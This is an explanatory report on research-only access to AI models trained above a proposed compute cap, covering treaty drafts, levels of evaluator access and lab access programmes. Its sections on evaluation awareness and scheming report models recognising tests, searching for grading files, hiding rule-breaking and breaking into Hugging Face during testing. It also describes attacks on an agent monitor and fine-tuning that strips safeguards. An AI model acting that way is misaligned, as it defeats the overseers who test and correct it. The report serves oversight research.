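# Research-only access to AI models trained above a compute cap

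## Compute caps and the models already above them

Some researchers and politicians want governments to agree on a cap on the computation used to train any new AI model. If they did, many models above the cap would already exist, and someone would have to decide what happens to them. One possible international rule is research-only access, which would keep those models but let only vetted AI safety researchers use them. Nobody has set up such a rule yet, though parts of it exist in how companies, government institutes and public computing centres give researchers access today.

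A large AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more, which determine what the model produces when someone types in a question. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. The finished weights are a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model (this is called inference) and train it further, for instance to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

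Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to build AI far smarter than people. It estimates that sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. The same chips would take two years to reach 10^24, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s would take under three hours.

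A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute used to train any new model. People worry about a model's abilities, but no one can reliably predict those before training, so the cap limits compute instead. Compute is a decent stand-in because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that governments can detect and count compute because it comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain.

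### Which models a cap would catch

Scher and colleagues set their cap at 10^24 FLOP and estimate that between 50 and 100 models were already above it in mid-2025, some only slightly. The table compares their figures for three models with two thresholds from existing law and policy, listed by Scholefield and colleagues, and with a calculation of what one large data centre can do.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of a 10^24 cap |
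|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| EU AI Act: model with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | 10 |
| Biden executive order of 2023: duty to report | 10^26 | 100 |
| 100,000 H100s running for 30 days | about 2.6 × 10^26 | 260 |

Companies seldom publish the training compute of their strongest closed models, whose weights stay on the company's own computers. The last row is therefore only an illustration, using the same assumptions about chip speed as Scher and colleagues, but it suggests how far above the cap the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are likely to be. A model trained with a few times 10^24 FLOP is a borderline case, so the way its compute is counted could determine whether it exceeds the cap. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether to count only the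 main training run or also later refinement.

Scher and colleagues put the cap below models that people already use every day because they want a buffer, since compute becomes a less reliable proxy for ability over time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that pace, a developer who trained exactly at the cap could match a model like gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half, when the same compute would go slightly more than five times as far (three to the power of 1.5). The draft also bans some AI research, partly to slow this progress. Being above the cap is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The cap is meant to limit what people build next, and the older models need to be judged separately.

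### Four ways to treat an over-cap model

Governments could order the owners to delete every over-cap model. Scher and colleagues cite an arms control precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what the great navies already had. The United States and other powers had to scrap dozens of large warships, which the treaty listed by name. But model weights are much easier to hide than battleships because they fit on a few drives, so no government could be sure that its rival had erased the last copy. Deletion would also destroy the best available examples of what safety researchers are trying to understand.

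Owners could instead seal the weights in secure storage, where nobody runs them. They would be able to use the models once the cap ends, but the models would provide no benefit until then, and the weights could still be stolen.

The politically easiest choice is to leave existing models in ordinary use. People keep the services they rely on, and the cap restricts only new training. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether a finished model can do serious harm when run without further training.

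The remaining choice is a research-only tier, which preserves an over-cap model but lets only approved researchers use it, for approved projects. This makes sense for a fairly narrow band of models. If a model is harmless, locking the public out deprives people of it for no benefit. If a model is so dangerous that running it even in a guarded laboratory is reckless, deleting it is the better policy. In between, there may be models that are too risky for general release but still worth studying. The tier's designers have to decide who qualifies as a researcher and how to stop the weights, or the abilities they carry, from leaking through the people with access. It is harder to tell whether the tier lowers risk at all, because research on a powerful model can make AI safer but can also teach people how to build a more powerful one.

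### What treaty proposals do with existing models

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 with the stated aim of halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. The rule on older models is spread over several articles, none of which requires anyone to delete or seal a model. Article VII would put large groups of chips under continuous monitoring, and the commentary treats running existing services, such as the current versions of ChatGPT, as a legitimate use of those chips.

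The draft would let everybody go on using older models that exceed the cap, but would sharply limit changes to them. Under Article II, any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as "post-training", and Article IV would ban a post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap on new models. Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would have no oversight. The limit applies to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, which looks like a gap.

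Two of the treaty's provisions come close to addressing research. The first would let the treaty's technical body grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, and these exceptions could allow new training above the cap under its supervision. The second, Article XIII, would let the body's own officials test models, but other countries would get no access to a model they hadn't trained unless its owner agreed. Article XIII covers models produced by declared training or post-training within the treaty's limits, so it appears to exclude an older over-cap model that nobody has retrained. Independent researchers would have only the access that a model's owner chose to give them.

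The leniency rests on Scher and colleagues' judgement that the models existing in August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to speed the arrival of superintelligence much. They concede that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would need to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. A research-only tier would matter in that situation.

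A year later the judgement looks shakier. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI found its model Astra to be extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. She adds that the outside testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This doesn't prove that Astra could cause a catastrophe, but it does mean that nobody can simply apply the 2025 assumption to the models of late 2026.

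An earlier text, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty for a global compute cap, goes to the other extreme. States would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, by civilians and by the military. The text makes no exception for existing systems. Read literally, it would require every owner, including safety researchers, to get rid of models above the cap. The draft also describes an international agency that would study very powerful AI to learn how to control it, but doesn't specify which models the agency would study.

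Several proposals in the review by Scholefield and colleagues exempt an international laboratory. Miotti and Wasil suggest elsewhere that a single multinational consortium could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge's treaty would allow a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory would also work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the treaty would forbid development by anyone. A tier for existing models is more modest than these exemptions because it doesn't allow new models to be built.

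Scholefield and colleagues reject such exemptions in their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty, which Barten (2025) summarises in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, would require audits, rather than a ban, for models above a compute threshold. Government AI safety institutes would audit every such model during development, and states would have to pause development if an institute found the risk unacceptable. The auditors would get white-box access, which lets them read and change a model's internals, or grey-box access, which shows them some internal information. Ordinary black-box access shows only inputs and outputs. The treaty would therefore give outsiders deep access, but only as public auditors with a fixed task. Pausing development is also an odd remedy for a model that its developer finished years ago.

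The closest proposal to a research-only tier concerns chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, possibly only models on an approved list. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the same group add that, with enough cooperation, states could set up internationally governed scientific preserves for training-capable chips. Such a preserve might well be a good place to keep an over-cap model, but the article doesn't suggest this and has no admission rules for researchers.

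None of these proposals works out a research-only tier. They either leave old models in general use, prohibit them outright, or set rules for models still in development.

### Weights that are already public

Even a perfect research-only tier could not control models whose weights developers have published for anyone to download, because no treaty can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many models above their cap are already public. They think it is infeasible to prevent people from using these models but still feasible to prevent large modifications, because heavy retraining needs many chips. Inspectors could perhaps stop big data centres from offering a published model as a service. However, their draft leaves groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which is enough hardware to run many published models.

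DeepSeek and OpenAI have released the weights of all three models in the table above, so a research-only tier could not restrict the over-cap models whose training compute is best known. It could restrict closed models if the rule took effect before their weights were published or stolen, and if a companion rule banned publishing them afterwards. That leaves fewer models, but they include the most capable ones.

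### Caps and pauses in late 2026

No government has adopted a cap, and the United States and China, the two that matter most, are not negotiating one in public. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported on 5 August that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter that summer. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. On 26 September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would begin talks by November. An AP-NORC poll from early October, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In November Nautilus still described both governments as refusing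 to slow AI through regulation. Late that month, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but not in writing, and Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, was meanwhile calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Advocates of a slowdown mostly reassure the public that nothing they use today would go away, and Rodriguez adds that researchers could also keep studying today's models.

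## What safety researchers need to see and change in a model

Studying a model can mean sending it questions and reading the answers, or changing the numbers inside it while it runs. Each poses different risks for the host (the body on whose computers the model runs), so the designers of a research-only tier would need to know which kind of access each project requires. Most of the vocabulary for describing access comes from two works. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked safety researchers what access they lacked. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that outsiders who can only question a model miss too much.

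### Kinds of access

The shallowest kind of access is sampling, in which a researcher sends the model a prompt and collects the reply. Researchers usually do this through an API, which lets a program send thousands of prompts automatically. Replies vary from run to run, so they have to repeat each prompt many times. Some APIs also show the probability the model gave to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), which can save a lot of repetition. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of opening its reply to a forbidden request with "Sure", a researcher would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing that once, but could read that chance from the probabilities after a single run.

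Someone who collects enough of a model's replies can train another model on them and copy some of the original's abilities, which is known as distillation. The model's probabilities reveal more than its replies do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator could use these probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, because a developer who has seen them can train the model to answer them.

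Many recent models write out their working before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, helps a researcher tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it, refused to, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Companies don't always share it. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, it had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Sharing chains of thought gives away more than sharing answers alone, because they are excellent material for distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). It is also unclear how long they will stay useful to researchers. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning was a good guide to what the model then did, but in June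 2026 it described the reasoning of a newer model, Mythos 5, as denser and harder to interpret.

Companies usually protect a finished model in two ways. They train it to refuse harmful requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous prompts and replies. Testing the model with both protections on shows what an ordinary user can get out of it, but not what it could do for someone who found a way round them. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version without the refusal training, and for permission to switch the classifiers off. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test both with and without the safety measures. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because the evaluator sees none of the model's internals, but it can still be very dangerous, since a malicious evaluator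 could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack.

Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on examples the researcher supplies. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, so a fine-tuning study can show what harmful behavior a thief or a determined customer could bring out. Alignment researchers also need fine-tuning to try new training methods, and deeper access lets them choose the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce. The danger is that the researcher ends up with a version that has no safeguards left. These runs are tiny compared with the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start to require reports. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on ten million tokens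 takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of that threshold.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. Researchers who can read them can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether, say, the model is representing a statement as false. Researchers who can also alter them can steer the model. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, describes a way to push a model towards confessing. The researchers collected activations at the model's 40th layer while it responded to prompts asking for honesty and to prompts asking for deception. They then multiplied the difference by 0.75 and added it at every position in the text. They had to recalculate the difference for each model because the same prompts produced different activations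 in each. A researcher therefore can't calculate it on a public model and use it to steer a closed one.

Full white-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change in any weight or input would change the output. Automated attacks use gradients to find prompts that make a model fail. This level of access also carries the greatest risk that the weights will leak. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights without much difficulty. Casper and colleagues propose a compromise they call "de facto" white-box access, in which researchers run any analysis they like on the host's computers but can't copy the weights. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

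A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to see when an ability or unwanted behavior appeared. They also value families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. Early checkpoints may predate the safety training, so a host would need to guard them as carefully as a helpful-only version.

Training data lets a researcher check whether a model worked something out or had already seen the answer. Researchers can also search it for harmful content. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets. Companies are reluctant to share the data because it reveals how they choose and filter it, and because much of it is under copyright dispute. Even basic facts about how a model was trained would help. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to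 a particular training method, and learned after publishing that the developer hadn't used it.

### What researchers asked for in 2023

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers. Five AI organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published 30 of them since 2020, and the other 36 cited those. Researchers used models built by their own organisation in 32 papers, models with public weights in 22, and an API alone in just six. The search began with companies' own papers, which partly explains this split, so the differences between fields are more informative. None of the 19 alignment papers or the 25 interpretability papers (which try to explain how a model works inside) relied on an API alone, while five of the 15 evaluation papers did.

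They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they took up. Seven interviewees also mentioned abilities that only appear in the largest models. One wanted to study how models keep track of variables such as x and y, but the public models of the time did this too poorly to be worth examining. Such abilities are probably the best argument for keeping an over-cap model available to researchers, although the argument weakens as better algorithms help models under the cap catch up.

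Bucknall and Trager therefore proposed a "research API". It would give researchers more information about the model, token probabilities, control over sampling, the ability to fine-tune, and access to families of related models. Old versions would also stay available so that other researchers could repeat experiments. A research-only tier should do this better than a commercial service, since its whole purpose is to keep the old model available.

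The advice left out reading and altering a model's internals, because this was considered too sensitive and the methods immature. One interviewee was fairly confident that no interpretability research was far enough along to settle questions about safety. That part of the advice is out of date, since Anthropic now uses such methods when it tests models before release.

### Why questions alone fall short

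When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of leading closed models could, as far as the public knew, do little more than send prompts and read replies. A model accepts a practically endless variety of inputs, so a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Testers also try only the prompts they think of. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

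Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers differently when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers. White-box access also lets the auditor train a probe to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the probe fails, the model probably isn't using that information, and the failure is stronger evidence of this than any number of even-handed answers.

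Researchers also find failures faster with white-box tools. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradient-based methods on public models, then tried those attacks on the closed ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It stresses that black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works whatever is inside the system, and shows how the system would behave in practice. It leaves open when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability tools are imperfect, so a probe may find nothing because the probe itself is poor. The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. The case for black-box audits is weakest where it assumes that a model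 behaves the same way in a test as in real use, and by 2026 there was good evidence that some models didn't.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues tried to turn these needs into a standard, focusing on outside evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build weapons. They define three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), which set the model access, information and time that evaluators get. Each higher level includes everything in the one below.

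| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: sampling, checkpoints, chain of thought, helpful-only version, classifiers on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control of sampling, classifier responses | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the classifiers themselves |
| Information | Topics in and left out of the training data, system prompt, design and performance of safety filters, statements about the company's own tests | Settings for tools and sampling, detailed description of the company's test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, safety datasets |
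| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or release decisions that hang on the result |

The levels are meant to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. This can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't describe what each involves. Charnock and colleagues match them to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They justify AL1 partly by analogy with the Code's rule for outside monitors of released models, who must get the chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safety measures. They reason that evaluators before release should get the same. They consider AL2 the state of the art because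 companies have offered most of its parts before. They count AL3 as more innovative because, as far as they could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this is one reading of a vague text. They relied on public information, so actual access may be better or worse than they think. Researchers also draw the boundaries between levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. A research-only tier could use these levels, but it would do better to grant each kind of access separately, because someone studying activations may not need the company's internal reports.

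### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability could pass an ordinary safety test and still misbehave in real use. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that the share of tests in which a model reasoned explicitly about being tested rose from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for an experimental model. Some models searched for the file that would grade them. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often.

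Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests can't deal with evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it may be in a test. Reading the chain of thought catches this only when the model writes it down. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that translates activations into English, and found unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains how such a translator can work. One network turns an activation into a description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the two train together until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Apollo reports that this method found signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of cases where the model had never written it down.

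These percentages are less reliable than they look. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the translated descriptions can contain false claims. The descriptions also depend on which layer the researchers examine. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that a probe may detect the format of a prompt rather than anything about testing.

Whether a model recognises a test matters mainly if it changes what the model does, and researchers have to intervene to find that out. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and counted covert actions, in which the model broke rules and hid it. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment requires editing the model's reasoning partway through, which ordinary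 black-box access doesn't allow.

Anthropic similarly used steering to suppress the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo reports that certain kinds of misbehaviour then increased somewhat. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's published results on Mythos Preview, the steered model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it and with harmful instructions from operators, but steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. So the model may be somewhat less safe in real use than in tests, but the experiment didn't reveal a hidden plan. Alternatively, steering may simply weaken refusals for reasons unrelated to testing.

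Apollo concludes that evaluators should get at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and the activations, which Charnock and colleagues had put at AL3. If a company steers its own models during tests, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent ability. Apollo also tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results, which its evidence doesn't fully support. The rule may be sensible for a very dangerous model, but Apollo is itself an evaluator and stands to gain from it.

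A research-only tier would make the problem slightly worse, because approved researchers would be the only users and the model would in effect always be under test. The only record of its behaviour in ordinary use would be any logs the company had kept from before the restriction.

### Looking only at the finished model

Most outside testing of a model happens just before release, when training is nearly over. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this testing could miss scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A finished model could escape detection if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning was too obscure for testers to follow. Earlier in training, it might have been clumsier or easier to read. Later training could then remove the visible signs but leave the goal in place. Apollo says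 it is very uncertain about this, and nobody has yet seen such a model outside an experiment, so nobody knows how well checks during training would work.

The simplest check is to test checkpoints. A company can run the evaluator's tests itself and send back the transcripts, or it can let the evaluator question the checkpoints directly, which is better because the evaluator can follow up on anything odd. Apollo also wants inspections of the training data and of the tasks and rewards used in training, because tests can't show whether training rewarded the model for scheming. It also wants companies to share a log of how they responded to warning signs. If developers repeatedly respond to alarming chains of thought by training on nicer-looking ones, they may teach the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning whatever it goes on to do.

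The secrets these checks expose need different kinds of protection. Training data and chains of thought are valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so the host can protect them by limiting how much leaves its computers. The details of a training algorithm may fit in a few sentences that an evaluator can remember, so network controls can't protect them and Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements. Apollo also suggests trying out the method on old training runs, whose secrets matter less. Models above the cap would be old runs almost by definition, which makes them good candidates. But the checkpoints, data and logs have to exist, so a research-only rule should order companies to keep them. A cap would also make secrets about getting more ability from the same compute more valuable, so sharing old runs would be riskier than Apollo assumes.

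Others want earlier testing because a model can be dangerous before its release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. UK AISI has suggested testing whenever a model passes the previous best during training. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety tests in July 2026, well before any public release.

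### How long evaluators get

The Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators seldom get that long. The figures in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them from public documents with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. They cover only cases with a published duration and may not be typical.

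| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
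| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less of access usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. TechBriefly (2025) relayed an account from testers who had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some of its worrying abilities only after two months.

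Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in the few days they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the voluntary system, in which evaluators have to keep on good terms with the companies. A research-only tier would remove the release date, which is the main reason testers have to hurry. Researchers could spend months on one model if somebody paid for the computers.

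### Matching projects to access

The table below gives the least access that would make each of five projects worth doing. It draws on the techniques listed in Casper and colleagues and the needs of the researchers in Bucknall and Trager, updated for evaluation awareness. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, has worked with 39 experts on a related matrix that covers types of access and risks.

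None of the five projects needs a copy of the weights. In Casper and colleagues' list, copying the weights is the only use of the model itself that requires full rather than de facto white-box access, so the host could keep the weights in every case. A project's access level is also a poor guide to its danger. The capability test needs only AL1 but gives a researcher access to a model with no safeguards, while the interpretability study needs AL3 but could often use harmless prompts.

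| Project | Least access | Model-access level | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test: can the model carry out a cyberattack? | Automated sampling of a helpful-only version with classifiers off, plus the raw chain of thought | AL1 | The model's full abilities, without safeguards |
| Safeguard test: do the refusals and filters hold? | Sampling of the protected version, with a switch for each classifier to show which layer blocked a request | AL1 | Working methods for getting round the safeguards |
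| Interpretability study: how does the model represent false statements? | Reading and altering activations on the host's computers, plus basic facts about the model's architecture | AL3 | Architecture, and possibly enough numbers to reconstruct some weights |
| Audit for hidden goals: does the model behave differently when it isn't being tested? | Raw chain of thought, reading and steering of activations, and checkpoints if they survive | AL3 | Chains of thought in bulk, and the same internals as an interpretability study |
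| Fine-tuning study: how many examples undo the safety training? | Training on the researcher's own examples and sampling of the result, with the altered copy kept by the host | AL2 | A version without safety training, and the recipe for making one |

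## How AI laboratories give outside researchers access

AI companies already let some outsiders study models whose weights they don't release. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, called this arrangement structured access. At the time, people mostly argued about whether developers should publish models or keep them secret. Shevlane pointed out that a model is a tool as well as information, so people can use it without having a copy. The developer runs the model on its own servers, decides what users may do with it, and has to stop them from bypassing those limits by altering the model or working out its design. OpenAI had done this in 2020 with GPT-3, which customers could query through an API but couldn't download.

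A research-only tier would apply the same idea to far fewer users. In Shevlane's version, the developer sets the conditions of access, and companies still do so in every programme they run today.

### Credits and early access

The easiest programmes to join offer free use of models that anyone can buy. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has given researchers up to $1,000 of API credit, and Anthropic has run a similar scheme for people working on AI safety and alignment. Applicants describe their projects, and company staff choose which to support. The credit pays for little research on AI agents, which process a lot of text. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's own researchers now spend around $600 a day on tokens, so a $1,000 grant would last one of them less than two days.

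Researchers with credits get roughly the same access as paying customers. They don't get a version without refusal training, so their access falls below AL1, the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. They also have to accept the company's usage rules, which can hinder research that consists of making a model misbehave.

Early access for safety testing goes further because it covers models the public can't use yet. OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for it in December 2024, before releasing its o3 model. However, the testers it later named were established organisations. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, OpenAI listed the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was about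 to launch.

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The outside teams choose their own methods but agree to terms on confidentiality and publication. Their tests of GPT-5 covered scheming, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things. Companies also release some models only to vetted cybersecurity or biology specialists for use in their work. That permission does not cover studying how the models work internally.

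### From reading documents to working on site

Some questions about a model are easier to answer from a company's files than from the model. In October 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models would sabotage its work. METR saw evidence that Anthropic had removed from the public version and concluded that, on balance, the company had good reasons for removing it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes its review of a later Anthropic report, for which it read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages cut from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

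For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than tie it to releases. That schedule would suit over-cap models because they would have no more releases to trigger a test.

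From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and issued them devices that never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently tell readers that it had.

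OpenAI also let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had too much material to analyse themselves in that time, so they handed much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

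### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies should bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with access close to that of its staff. On 15 October the company said it had begun doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but that some of the evidence would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Evaluators therefore examine the evidence on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can.

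Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators get | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrowly scoped investigation | The evaluator, with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, without approval but subject to redactions |
| Third | Access like an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

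SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is on the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model testing, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Reuters did not name anyone on the second tier.

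METR is the only evaluator on the third. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This probably matters as much as the hardware, because someone new to a company seldom knows which document to ask for, and a colleague who has worked on the problem can tell them.

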